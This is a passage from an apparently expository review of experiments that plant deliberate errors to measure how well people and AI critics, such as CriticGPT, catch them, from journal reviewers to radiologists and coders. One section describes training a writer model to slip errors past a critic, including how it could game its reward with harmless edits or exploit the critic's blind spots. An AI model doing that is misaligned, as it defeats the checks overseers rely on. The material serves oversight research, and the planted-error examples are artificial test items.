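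Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, then did the planting. For each correct pair it picked the categories that could apply, wrote an altered translation for each one, and recorded the category, the location and an explanation. In one altered theorem, f + g stands where the English has f times g. Two filters followed:

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Correct pairs to start from | 17,825 |
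| Altered translations | 70,832 |
| Altered translations that Lean accepts | 56,673 |
| Altered translations that also pass the label check | 52,521 |

For the label check, Claude Sonnet 4 compared each altered theorem with the original and assigned a category again. This removed 7% of the theorems that Lean had accepted. The same model had planted the errors, so it could repeat a misunderstanding from that step.

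Simple rules can plant errors with even less effort, for example by changing a constant or an exponent, or by turning "equals" into "does not equal". Wang and colleagues applied six such rules to the same starting pairs and trained a second model on the results. When tested on errors that Claude had planted, this model flagged only 5% of the flawed translations, whereas the model trained on Claude's errors flagged 84%. The researchers conclude that rule-based errors train a model to detect surface signs such as a changed number. The test favoured the model trained on Claude's errors because its training data came from the same process, but that seems unlikely to fully explain such a large gap.

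The same approach works on longer documents. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. A model received a paper's full source text and a description of one of 33 kinds of error, then proposed a single edit. Each paper had one clean copy and three flawed copies, each with four errors of different types.

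### Models trained to plant errors

A model that plants errors on request is not especially good at making them hard to find. As future work, McAleese and colleagues suggested training a model to plant subtle errors, which they hoped would also be closer to the errors models make naturally.

In the simplest arrangement, one model, the writer, adds an error to a sound output, and another, the critic, reviews the result. Training rewards the critic for finding the error and the writer for getting it past the critic. As the critic improves, the writer has to plant subtler errors, which give the critic harder practice.

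The writer can exploit that reward by making harmless edits, which are the easiest to get past a critic. For example, no honest critic would flag a renamed variable in the `moving_average` function. The writer should therefore earn its reward only when the critic misses the edit and a separate check shows that the edit broke something. Renaming the variable breaks nothing, and any critic would notice if the whole loop were deleted, but deleting the `+ 1` can meet both conditions.

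The separate check can be a set of unit tests for code or the known answer for a calculation. Advice and essays have no such check, so trained error writers would be least reliable on these tasks, which are also where raters most need testing.

A writer trained against a single critic may also learn to exploit that critic's blind spots rather than to make errors that are subtle in general. If the critic never comments on dates, the writer will soon plant mostly date errors, and the critic's detection rate will fall because of that one weakness. Training against several critics and requiring a range of error types would reduce this problem.

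### Severity labels

Some planters decide in advance how bad each error should be. Zubeldia and colleagues defined three levels of severity, which they call subtle, clear and blatant, for each of four types of error. These are examples from their astrophysics papers:

| Error type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citations | A probability quoted from another paper changes from 14.3% to 16.5% | Something that a cited paper observed becomes a prediction from simulations | An upper limit on the energy of cosmic-ray protons becomes a lower limit |
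| Numerics | A value of 0.34 becomes 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body | A computation that took 13 hours now takes 6 minutes instead of 4, in a sentence claiming a 200-fold speedup | 14 dwarf galaxies become 140 in the abstract |
| Mathematics | A sum starts at n = 0 instead of n = 1 | A sum becomes a product | The formula for γ² in special relativity gains a square root |
| General issues | "Effect" becomes "affect" | An "expanding phase" becomes a "contracting phase" | The abstract claims that costs grow steeply, while the body says they grow only mildly |

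These labels mix two properties, how much harm an error does and how hard it is to find. Writing "affect" for "effect" does no harm. The sum that starts at n = 0 has the same label, but its extra term divides by zero, so the formula has no value. An error can therefore be both severe and subtle. Lean's subtraction can also cause such an error, because a theorem containing a − b can look exactly like the English statement but mean something different when b is larger than a.

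Blatant errors can also be hard to find. The researchers classify the altered formula for γ² as a "wrong-but-plausible formula", and a reader who has forgotten special relativity would have no reason to question it.

Zubeldia and colleagues designed the labels to be comparable within each type of error, but they warn that the same label can mean different difficulty in different types. In their study, the three levels were equally common in every type, yet one AI reviewer found 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers and only 18% of the citation errors. A reviewer can catch the false count of 140 galaxies by reading the rest of the paper, which lists 14, but has to open or remember the cited paper to catch the change from 14.3% to 16.5%. Difficulty also varied between fields. General knowledge of the field was enough to expose 14 of the 45 citation errors in the machine-learning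 papers, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics.

Grading harm on its own scale avoids some of this confusion. Saunders and colleagues had people rate each flaw they reported as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the last. A critical flaw is therefore meant to be about eight times as severe as a minor one, however long it took to find.

### Subtlety as a miss rate

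Researchers can also measure subtlety, rather than label it in advance, by counting how often unassisted people or a fixed critic miss the error. McAleese and colleagues did this and found that their inserted bugs were both more severe and harder to catch than those in the comparison set. They used ratings of each bug's severity and separately recorded how often human reviews of the code covered all its clear and severe problems, so they could have found one difference without the other.

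Measuring the miss rate for a single error requires many raters. Saunders and colleagues assigned one unassisted person to each misleading summary, and these people missed 73% of the intended flaws. That figure is an average over the whole set, so it can't be used to tell which summaries had subtle flaws. Even ten raters per error would give only a rough estimate. If seven of them missed an error, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would be about 35% to 93%.

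Chance can also make an ordinary error look subtle. Imagine 1,000 errors, each of which any rater has a 60% chance of catching. If three raters look at every error, all three will miss about 64 of them. If a researcher keeps those 64 as the "hardest" errors and shows them to new raters, each new rater will still catch about 60%, the same share as for the rest. If the original three raters instead reviewed the 64 again with help from a critic, their catch rate would rise from 0% to about 60% even if the critic had no effect, and the critic would seem to have caused the improvement. Researchers should therefore sort errors by difficulty using one group of raters and run the experiment on another.

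Measured subtlety also depends on how much time raters have and how sure they must be before they flag an error. Using a fixed critic model removes this variation and costs little, but the model may not find the same errors hard that people do. A model that knows Lean well might immediately flag a suspicious subtraction that a mathematician overlooks. And if a study classifies errors as subtle because a particular critic missed them, a later finding that this critic does badly on subtle errors simply follows from the definition.

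### Checking the planted errors

#### Is the altered output really wrong?

An edit can pass automatic validation without making the text wrong. The validator that Zubeldia and colleagues used accepted an edit if the text to be replaced occurred exactly once, the replacement changed it, all citation keys stayed the same and the paper still compiled. In one astrophysics paper, the planted error deletes "Schechter-like" from "the Schechter-like parametric model", which comes from an earlier paper. The researchers count this as an error because the word identifies the kind of model. But the shorter sentence is still true, so a reviewer who doesn't flag it has arguably missed nothing.

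Wang and colleagues asked Lean experts to check samples of the model's planted errors. The experts judged that the model had chosen a suitable category and introduced the intended error in 188 of 240 cases (78%). They agreed with the label check more often, in 86% of cases. In a separate inspection of 200 examples, 196 had the right category.

However, a correctly labeled planted error may not be a real error. Wang and colleagues illustrate a missing premise with a theorem about real numbers: if a/b = 1, then a = b. They consider omitting the condition b ≠ 0 a suitably subtle error, and deleting a/b = 1 too destructive. But a/b = 1 already rules out b = 0, because a/0 has no value in ordinary mathematics and equals 0 in Lean. Omitting the condition departs from the source's wording, so the label "missing premise" is correct, but it doesn't change the theorem's meaning, and a rater who approves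 the theorem has approved a true statement.

The most convincing check that a planted flaw is real is a demonstration of harm, such as a unit test that the altered code fails or a number for which the altered formula gives the wrong answer. Where this is not possible, the researcher can ask experts who do not know which version is the original, as the *Tampered ML* researchers did. Saunders and colleagues assumed that the flaws the planters described were real.

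#### Did the edit leave a trace?

Planting an error might leave traces, such as an odd variable name, a change of spacing or a sentence in a different style. Raters could then learn to spot edits instead of errors, and their detection rate would not apply to natural errors, which lack these traces.

McAleese and colleagues tested for this by training classifiers to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. The training data were pairs of good and bad code, plus examples from other sources to make the classifiers as strong as possible. Half the test items were tampered code, so guessing would have been right half the time. Small models did poorly, and performance improved smoothly with model size. Even a small model should be able to learn an obvious trace, so the result suggests there was none.

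The improvement in larger models is harder to interpret, because a large classifier might get the same score by detecting the bug itself or by detecting the habits of human editors. Contractors could help separate these explanations by making harmless edits of similar size in the clean copies, so that both versions show signs of editing and only the bug distinguishes them.

A classifier is useful for detecting traces of insertion, but it is a poor measure of subtlety, because a bug it misses isn't necessarily hard to find. In the tenth of cases where their largest classifier was most confidently wrong, McAleese and colleagues found that critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

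#### Did the edit cause other errors?

One edit often has several consequences. Deleting the `+ 1` from `moving_average` drops the last average and makes the function return nothing when the list is as long as the window. A rater who reports only the empty result has found a symptom of the planted error, and study designers should state in the reference description whether that counts. In a long document, every passage that conflicts with the edit gives the reviewer another chance to notice it. Changing 14 galaxies to 140 conflicts with a sentence in the body and a table with 14 rows, so it is easier to find than a change to a number that appears only once.

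Several planted errors in one document might also interfere with each other, because a reviewer who finds a blatant one may stop looking or look harder. Zubeldia and colleagues assigned the severity of each type of error independently, so they could test whether the severity of the other errors in a copy affected detection. They found no measurable effect. They could not test whether the presence of other errors matters, because that would have required copies with a single error each, and they lacked the resources for that.

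#### Was the original sound?

Editing an original that is already flawed may not have the intended effect. For example, if a translated theorem is missing the condition n > 0, a model told to add an unnecessary condition may add that one and repair the theorem. Wang and colleagues therefore excluded MiniF2F and ProofNet, two popular collections of formal mathematics in which earlier researchers had found many mistranslations.

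Few originals have been scrutinized that closely. The recent preprints that Zubeldia and colleagues used may have contained natural errors, so researchers should check a complaint about a copy with no planted errors before counting it as a false alarm.

### One lemma with three invalid steps

A short proof shows how these checks work in practice. The lemma is that if 6 divides n², where n is a whole number, then 6 divides n. This proof is sound:

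1. Since 6 divides n², the primes 2 and 3 both divide n².
2. A prime that divides n × n must divide n, so 2 and 3 both divide n.
3. Because 2 and 3 are different primes, their product, 6, divides n.

The planter leaves the lemma and the first two steps alone and replaces step 3 with one of these:

| Intended subtlety | New step 3 |
| --- | --- |
| Blatant | Because 2 and 3 both divide n, so does their sum, 5, and therefore 6 divides n. |
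| Clear | Whenever two numbers both divide n, so does their product, and therefore 6 divides n. |
| Subtle | Because 2 and 3 are different numbers, their product, 6, divides n. |

All three versions are equally severe in that each leaves the lemma unproved. The lemma is still true, so a rater who only tests it on a few numbers will find nothing wrong with any version.

The blatant version is easy to validate, because when n is 6, both 2 and 3 divide n but 5 does not. The step also contains a second error, since 6 would not have to divide n even if 5 did. The planter should either mention both errors in the reference description or rewrite the step so that it contains only one.

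The clear version makes a general claim that one counterexample refutes: 4 and 6 both divide 12, but their product, 24, does not. A short program could search for such a counterexample, and the planter can include it in the reference description to help graders recognise a hit.

The subtle version changes one word, from "primes" to "numbers", and every individual statement is still true. The numbers 2 and 3 are different, and 6 does divide n. A program that tests each statement separately will find no error. The error is in the inference marked by "because", so the planter has to test the reasoning on other numbers. When n is 6, the different numbers 2 and 6 both divide n, but their product, 12, does not. The same reasoning would also "prove" that 12 divides n whenever 12 divides n², which is false for n = 6.

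Even so, some mathematicians would call this a careless explanation rather than an error, since step 1 already identifies 2 and 3 as primes. The planter should show the sound and altered versions to several mathematicians without saying which is which, and drop the item if they disagree about whether the step is valid.

The three labels are still predictions. To test them, the researcher would give each version to a separate group of raters. With 40 raters per version, a miss rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the test could distinguish a clear error from a subtle one only if their miss rates differed greatly.

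If the mathematicians object to the subtle version, the planter could state the false rule outright so that no one could deny the fault, but that would turn it into the clear version. The hardest errors to find are often close to harmless omissions, so they are also the hardest to validate. A planter who keeps only errors that every expert accepts will tend to discard the subtle ones.

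## Experiments on people working without AI critiques

In experiments where people worked without AI critiques, they caught from about a quarter to about nine-tenths of the planted errors. The low figures come from reviewers of medical research papers and the high ones from radiologists proofreading reports. Programming students in one study scored near the bottom of the range.

### Journal reviewers

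The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, tested its own reviewers in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). The researchers took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. The trials dealt with medical records and communication, so reviewers from any branch of medicine could follow them. Reviewers had three weeks for each paper. They knew the papers were part of a study and were unpaid for their reviews.

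Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported results for 607 reviewers. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. They most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments that can make the groups differ from the start. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

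Reviewers varied widely around these averages. If everyone had the same 29% chance of catching each error in the first paper, independently of the others, the number caught per review would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, reports an actual standard deviation of 1.9. If some errors were harder to catch than others, the expected spread would be smaller, so the excess must come from differences between reviewers, perhaps in skill, effort or how soon they stopped.

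Several reviewers would find more errors than one, but would still miss many. At a detection rate of 29%, two reviewers working separately would together find at most 49% of the major errors, and three would find at most 64%. They would find fewer if some errors are hard for everybody to catch.

An earlier *BMJ* experiment, published in 1998, gave a similar result. The researchers inserted eight errors into a paper, and the 221 reviewers who returned a report commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports detectably changed that number, but reviewers who did not know who had written the paper were less likely to recommend rejection. Rejection rates are therefore a poor substitute for detection rates, because a reviewer's verdict can change even when the number of errors they find does not.

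#### Whether training helped

After the reviewers had assessed the first paper, Schroter and colleagues gave one group a full-day workshop on appraising randomised trials and another a self-taught package on the same material. A control group got no training. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third about six months after that. Two researchers who did not know which group a reviewer was in counted the errors each review caught, and their counts agreed closely.

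| Group | Major errors found in paper 2 (of 9) | Major errors found in paper 3 (of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

Trained reviewers found about one more major error than untrained reviewers in the second paper. In the third, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment for earlier performance. The trained groups found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, but the untrained group improved more, so the smaller gap doesn't show that reviewers forgot their training. Everyone received the papers in the same order, so we can't tell how much of any change came from practice and how much from the third paper being easier. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a pilot trial with ten planted errors in each of five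 neurology papers, reduced this problem by making the first and last papers both reports of randomised trials. Varying the order between reviewers would address it more fully.

Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often. For the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group did so, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Schroter and colleagues regarded rejection as the right recommendation for papers this bad. But the reviewers never saw a sound version of any paper, so a course that only taught people to reject more would have produced the same improvement. The error counts are better evidence of skill because a reviewer has to name a specific flaw, though listing more complaints would also raise the counts.

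Later reviews also found little evidence that short courses help. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve the ability to detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though results varied widely between trials.

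In the *BMJ* study, reviewers who completed only the first review found 2.11 major errors on average, while those who went on to complete at least one more found 2.67 in that first review. The averages for the second and third papers therefore probably overstate what the original group would have caught.

### Students reading short programs

In *Decoding Logic Errors*, Macneil, Tran and colleagues (2023) showed first-year students three functions in C, a programming language, each with a single loop that processed a list of numbers. The code was short and, unlike some of the flaws planted in research papers, its bugs were not matters of judgement. Each function came in an intact version and three faulty ones, each with one planted bug: a wrong operator, a wrong expression or a loop that ran outside the list. The students worked during a lab session, and 964 gave complete responses. For each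 function, they first described what they thought it was for and then listed any errors. They were told that the code might contain one or more small errors but might also be correct.

Students named the planted bug in 34.5% of their answers about faulty code, with rates from 28% to 46% across the nine faulty versions. When the code had no planted bug, the researchers scored 92.8% of answers as correct.

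The students' hit rate of 0.345 and false-alarm rate of 0.072 count different events. A hit required the student to name the planted bug, whereas any complaint about intact code counted as a false alarm. Taken at face value, the rates give a sensitivity (d') of about 1.06 and a criterion (c) of about 0.93, which suggest that the students had some ability to tell faulty code from sound code but were reluctant to complain. If both rates had counted any complaint, the hit rate would have been higher, and so would d'.

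A bigger problem is that Macneil and colleagues treated a blank answer as a statement that the code had no bugs. Of the 700 answers they scored on intact code, 483 were blank. Of the 217 that contained any text, 51 (24%) reported a bug that was not there. Much of the 92.8% therefore comes from students who wrote nothing.

The researchers found no significant difference in the number of blanks between the four versions of the code, so many of the misses on faulty code were probably blanks too. Some of those students may have read the function carefully and found nothing, and others may have skipped the question. If half the answers about faulty code were blank and all of those students had skipped it, the students who tried would have caught 69% of the bugs. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows how much the 34.5% depends on how blanks are interpreted. An explicit "I found no errors"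 option would have removed most of the doubt.

The same study also tested two language models on the functions. GPT-4 named the planted bug in 99.2% of its answers about faulty code, but it did much worse than the students on intact code. The paper's text reports that GPT-4 correctly passed 42.2% of intact functions, while the counts in the paper's table come to 19 out of 90, or 21%.

### Radiologists proofreading reports

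Doctors often rely on radiologists' written reports of scans when treating patients. In 2024, Gertz, Dratsch and colleagues, in *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, collected 200 reports from one hospital and inserted 150 errors into 100 of them. They deleted or added material, misspelled words, swapped left and right, and made other mistakes. Six radiologists then looked for the errors: two seniors, two attending physicians (fully qualified) and two residents (still in specialist training).

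Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors on average, while attending physicians and residents each averaged 80.0%. GPT-4 caught 82.7%, so it performed about as well as most of the radiologists.

Seniority seems to have raised the share of errors caught by nine percentage points, but only two of the radiologists were senior. The better senior caught 142 of the 150 errors. Since the two averaged 134, the other must have caught 126, or 84%. The two seniors therefore differed from each other by more than the average senior differed from the average resident. Planting more errors would measure these six radiologists more precisely, but only a study with more radiologists could show what seniority does in general.

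The 100 unaltered reports make it possible to measure how often readers object to reports with no planted errors, which the *BMJ* study could not do. But the detection rates don't account for these objections, so they may partly reflect a readiness to query anything unusual.

The experiment may also have been easier than ordinary work. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* attributes errors in real reports partly to unreliable speech recognition and partly to fatigue under a rising workload. Fatigue that leads people to make mistakes will probably also lead them to overlook those mistakes, and an experiment that asks radiologists to concentrate on finding errors is unlikely to reproduce that effect.

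### What moves the detection rate

The three experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Schroter and colleagues | Macneil and colleagues | Gertz and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readers | 607 journal reviewers | 964 first-year students | 6 radiologists |
| Material | Research papers | Functions with one loop | Radiology reports |
| Planted errors | 9 major and 5 minor per paper | 1 per faulty function | 150 across 100 reports |
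| Time | Three weeks allowed | Part of a lab session | 25 seconds per report for the fastest reader |
| What readers knew | The papers were part of a study | The code might or might not have errors | Their task was to detect errors |
| Items without planted errors | None | An intact version of each function | 100 other reports |
| Detection rate | 29–33% of major errors | 34.5% | 80–89% |

Expertise does not explain the order of the catch rates. The *BMJ* reviewers were experienced researchers or doctors, yet they caught a smaller share of the errors than first-year students did. Within a single task, more expertise probably helps. The best evidence here is the *BMJ* training experiment, in which trained reviewers caught about one more error in nine. Years of practice might help more than the short course it tested, but the *EduPanel* experts still missed over half of the planted errors in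 their own field.

The time readers spent also doesn't predict which group did best. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in the *BMJ* experiment spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper after training and 109 without it, yet they missed about seven in ten major errors. The fastest radiologist needed less than half a minute per report. More time might still have helped either group, but finding out would require giving similar readers different time limits on the same material, which none of the three experiments did. The results from the untimed raters of summaries show that removing the limit altogether is not enough.

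Longer work gives readers more to check, and it makes some errors harder to see because the conflicting passages are far apart. This comparison is also confounded, because a research paper is longer than a radiology report and also needs a different kind of reading. Anyone can see a misspelling on the page, but a reviewer can only notice biased randomisation by knowing how a trial should assign its patients and comparing that with what was done.

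The kind of error has the clearest effect on detection, because detection varies by error among people reading the same paper. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected each *BMJ* paper caught the biased randomisation, while the average across all major errors and all reviewers was around 30%. Part of that difference arose because the reviewers who rejected the papers were better at finding errors generally. But biased randomisation was also the most frequently detected error in all three papers, so it must have been easier to catch than the rest.

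The effect of warning people about errors is less clear. Macneil and colleagues suspect that their students would have caught fewer bugs in ordinary work, where nobody tells them to look. The 1998 *BMJ* experiment could have tested this, because two of its groups differed only in whether they knew they were in a study, but the published averages combine those groups. Overall, the reviewers who knew about the study also did badly, so knowing they were being tested did not guarantee a careful search.

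An experiment can also change how people read in ways the experimenter did not intend. Some reviewers in the later *BMJ* experiment searched for the papers online and found that journals had already published them. Schroter and colleagues report that some of these reviewers assumed the papers must be good, while others realised that somebody had deliberately added errors and looked harder for them.

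### Errors that readers saw but did not report

Reviewers may notice errors that they leave out of their reviews, as Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, objected in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had unknowingly reviewed a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors. According to the journal's former editor, no reviewer found more than five. Her review called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller list, which the journal never requested. She is sure that many other reviewers also wrote just enough to get the paper rejected.

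She is clearly right about her own review, and Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may have stopped in the same way. If so, the detection rate depends on how many errors the experimenter plants. A reviewer who always stops after three errors will score 33% on a paper with nine and 100% on a paper with three, despite reading both the same way.

The spread of the *BMJ* results rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that every reviewer stopped after at most three major errors. With that limit, an average of 2.58 would allow a standard deviation of at most about 1.04, but the actual figure was 1.9, so many reviewers must have listed more than three. They could still have stopped at different points, so we can't tell from this calculation how many errors they saw.

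Better evidence comes from the reviewers who did not recommend rejection, who listed fewer errors than those who did. If early stopping accounted for most of the misses, they should have listed more. Greenhalgh stopped because she had already decided to reject her paper, but someone who recommends publication, perhaps after revision, has no such reason to stop and has good reason to tell the authors what needs fixing. At the first review, 30% of the reviewers who stayed in the study and 42% of those who later dropped out did not recommend rejection.

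These reviewers may have noticed the errors and thought them unimportant. A reviewer might recognise the biased randomisation but decide that the trial was still useful. That reviewer would have detected the error, but the editor would receive the same favourable recommendation as if the reviewer had missed it.

Early stopping is a much weaker explanation for the students' misses. Each faulty function had one planted bug, the instructions asked for every error, and students did not have to give an overall verdict that a single complaint could settle. Some may have skipped the question or found the wrong fault, but few can have listed so many serious problems that they didn't bother to add the planted one.

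How much the objection matters depends on what the review is for. A journal editor deciding whether to publish doesn't need a complete list of flaws, and Greenhalgh's three were enough, but an author repairing the paper needs all of them. Raters comparing two AI answers for training are closer to the editor's position, because a rater who notices a wrong figure and marks the answer down has done the job even without mentioning the figure.

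Experimenters can separate errors that readers missed from errors they noticed but didn't report by planting a single error per item, asking for a complete list of problems and paying for each valid one. After the review, they can also show each reader descriptions of the errors that reader left out and ask which ones the reader had noticed. Some people will claim to have noticed an error out of embarrassment or because it now seems obvious, so the list should also include descriptions of errors that were never in the work. If readers claim to have noticed 30% of the real errors they left out and 25% of the invented ones, they had noticed hardly any of the real errors they left out.

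## Experiments that give people AI critiques

A model's critique can point a rater to a flaw they would have missed. When people reviewed deliberately misleading summaries, those with model-written critiques found the intended flaw 18 percentage points more often than those without. But when developers reviewed programs containing planted problems, a ChatGPT review did not detectably help them find more of the problems. Few other experiments have compared people with and without AI critiques on planted errors, so most of the remaining evidence concerns natural errors.

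### Misleading summaries

For each question about a passage, Saunders and colleagues used three summaries: one from their model, an honest one from a contractor and a misleading one from the same contractor. Two raters reviewed each summary, one with model-written critiques and one without. Each of the six conditions had a different rater, so nobody reviewed the same passage twice. The raters had no time limit and were told to list as many problems as they could.

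Assisted raters saw eight critiques, minus any duplicates, from the same model that had written the model summaries. Each critique had a helpfulness score, the model's estimate of how likely a person was to judge it valid and helpful. Raters could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the ones they used. The scores did not always match people's judgments. In a sample from another of the researchers' experiments, the model gave a score of 0.83 to a critique that a person had marked as unhelpful. The critique objected that a summary of a woman's family life left out her father's opposition to her marriage.

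Assisted raters found the intended flaw in 45 ± 5% of the misleading summaries, and unassisted raters found it in 27 ± 5%, where ± is one standard error. The standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so the 18-point gain has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 32 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gain this large, but its true size is very uncertain. The interval is probably a little too wide because the calculation treats the two groups as unrelated, although they reviewed the same summaries.

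In an earlier trial, raters listed 0.74 critiques per summary without help, 1.06 when shown four model critiques and 1.31 when shown eight. They spent about six minutes on each summary in all three cases. In the main experiment, minor critiques increased the most, though raters also reported more major and critical ones.

Assisted raters were also harsher on the model's own summaries, which had no planted flaws. They found fault with 78% of these summaries and rated them 4.9 out of 7 on average, while unassisted raters found fault with 54% and rated them 5.6. Unassisted raters must have missed some of the summaries' natural flaws, but a greater readiness to complain among assisted raters would have had the same effect on the results.

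#### The validity check

Saunders and colleagues also asked the contractors who had written the misleading summaries to judge every critique of those summaries, to see whether assisted raters were accepting bad suggestions. The contractors judged 71% of the assisted group's critiques valid and 73% of the unassisted group's. Assisted raters made 0.96 ± 0.09 valid critiques per summary and unassisted raters made 0.62 ± 0.07, a difference of about three standard errors.

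The percentage of critiques that were valid stayed nearly constant, but the number of invalid critiques rose. If 0.96 valid critiques are 71% of the total, assisted raters made about 1.35 critiques per summary, of which 0.39 were invalid. The same calculation gives 0.23 invalid critiques per summary for unassisted raters. Assistance increased valid critiques by about 55% and invalid ones by about 70%. These figures are too imprecise to show that the share of invalid critiques rose, but they suggest that raters did not use the model's list only to find real flaws.

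The check also relied on planters to judge critiques of their own work. A planter who knows what is wrong with a summary may read a vague complaint as referring to that flaw, and may resist criticism of sentences that were meant to be sound. These habits would bias the comparison if they affected the two groups differently. That could happen if planters read the model's wording differently from a person's, because most critiques in the assisted group were the model's unedited text. Independent judges with the reference description would have been better. The check also covered only misleading summaries, so it couldn't measure how often the critiques led raters to reject a sound one.

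#### Comparing two answers

RLHF raters usually compare answers instead of listing flaws, and Saunders and colleagues had first tried to help people make those comparisons. They treated the combined judgement of five unassisted people as correct. Human-written critiques significantly improved a single rater's accuracy by that standard. Model-written critiques improved it slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped the experiment because it needed so much labelling.

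### Contractors working with CriticGPT

In the CriticGPT study, contractors reviewed code that ChatGPT had written. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult manuals. In the assisted condition, McAleese and colleagues filled in the review form with CriticGPT's critique before the contractor began. Contractors often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

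Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They modestly preferred critiques from the human-AI teams, choosing them over those from unaided contractors 60.4% of the time (69% confidence interval 58.0% to 62.8%). A 69% interval extends about one standard error either way, so the 95% interval is about 56% to 65%, which excludes the 50% expected if the contractors had no preference.

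The team experiment used natural bugs that earlier raters had already caught, so it left out the bugs for which help would matter most. Readers could easily mistake its result for one about planted bugs, because the same paper reports how many of those CriticGPT caught. The result is also a preference rather than a detection rate, since the overall rating covered accuracy, conciseness and general usefulness as well as whether the critique found the bug.

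The teams did not clearly improve on CriticGPT alone. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to those of unaided people 62.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the teams' 60.4%. The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those of unaided people, but no more so than CriticGPT's. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT mainly helped by removing some of its nitpicks and false alarms.

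#### Answers that a rater had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of it not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second rater judged "flawless" answers similarly poor 6% of the time.

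The 24% and 6% figures refer to different sets of answers, so they don't show that critiques quadrupled the number of problems people found. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers are poor and that any second rater would notice. If CriticGPT flags 250 answers, including those 60, then 24% of the flagged answers are poor. In that case, CriticGPT would have picked out the poor answers, but its critiques would not have helped anyone see a problem they would otherwise have missed.

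The contractors also had a different task, which was to decide whether a specific complaint was right and how much it mattered. Nobody had an independent record of which complaints were true. Measuring the effect of the critiques would require a second group of contractors to review the same flagged answers without seeing the critiques. The result is still useful for deciding which answers to review again, because good sorting is enough for that.

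#### Competition problems

In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues used difficult problems from programming competitions. They sampled solutions from ChatGPT until they had pairs in which one solution passed the automatic tests and the other failed. Contractors saw both solutions, each with a critique, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed. They could not run the code. The critiques improved their accuracy slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

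The contractors had to choose between two solutions, so a greater readiness to complain could not have improved their scores. The same was true of the comparison task that Saunders and colleagues abandoned, and the model's critiques made no clear difference there either. The gains in the other experiments came from tasks in which people listed problems, so a greater readiness to complain may explain part of those gains.

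Critiques may still improve judgement. McAleese and colleagues suspect that these ones weren't good enough. They had used a lot of computing power to find solutions that passed, but generated only one critique per solution, from an early critic that failed to spot the bugs. A critique that doesn't mention the bug gives a contractor no reason to prefer the working solution. Human-written critiques helped in the earlier comparison task, which also suggests that good ones can help people choose.

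### Developers reviewing code with planted issues

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of AI help in finding planted errors in code. The researchers planted 48 issues in six short programs, each with a Java and a Python version. Most were weaknesses such as duplicated code or documentation that did not match the program. The rest, 22% of the issues in Java and 36% in Python, were functional faults. The researchers avoided obvious faults, such as bugs that crash the program.

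Twenty-nine developers wrote the 72 reviews in the analysis, 24 under each of three conditions. In one, they worked alone. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that named every planted issue. The researchers had written that review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was generated automatically.

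| | Alone | With ChatGPT's review | With a complete review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted issues reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues in the review provided (mean) | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Provided issues that developers kept (mean) | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |

ChatGPT's reviews covered 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers who started from them covered only slightly more. One bug that ChatGPT missed made a program use base 8 instead of base 16 when converting numbers to hexadecimal. The extra issues in the assisted reviews were mostly less serious than the planted ones. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's additional issues an average of 1.6.

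The study found no improvement, but 24 reviews are too few to rule out an effect. The researchers estimate that ChatGPT's review left the odds of catching an issue almost unchanged, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from half to twice the odds. Developers who catch 50% of issues alone might therefore catch anywhere from about 33% to 67% with ChatGPT's review. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each developer judged several issues and one careless reviewer would miss many of them.

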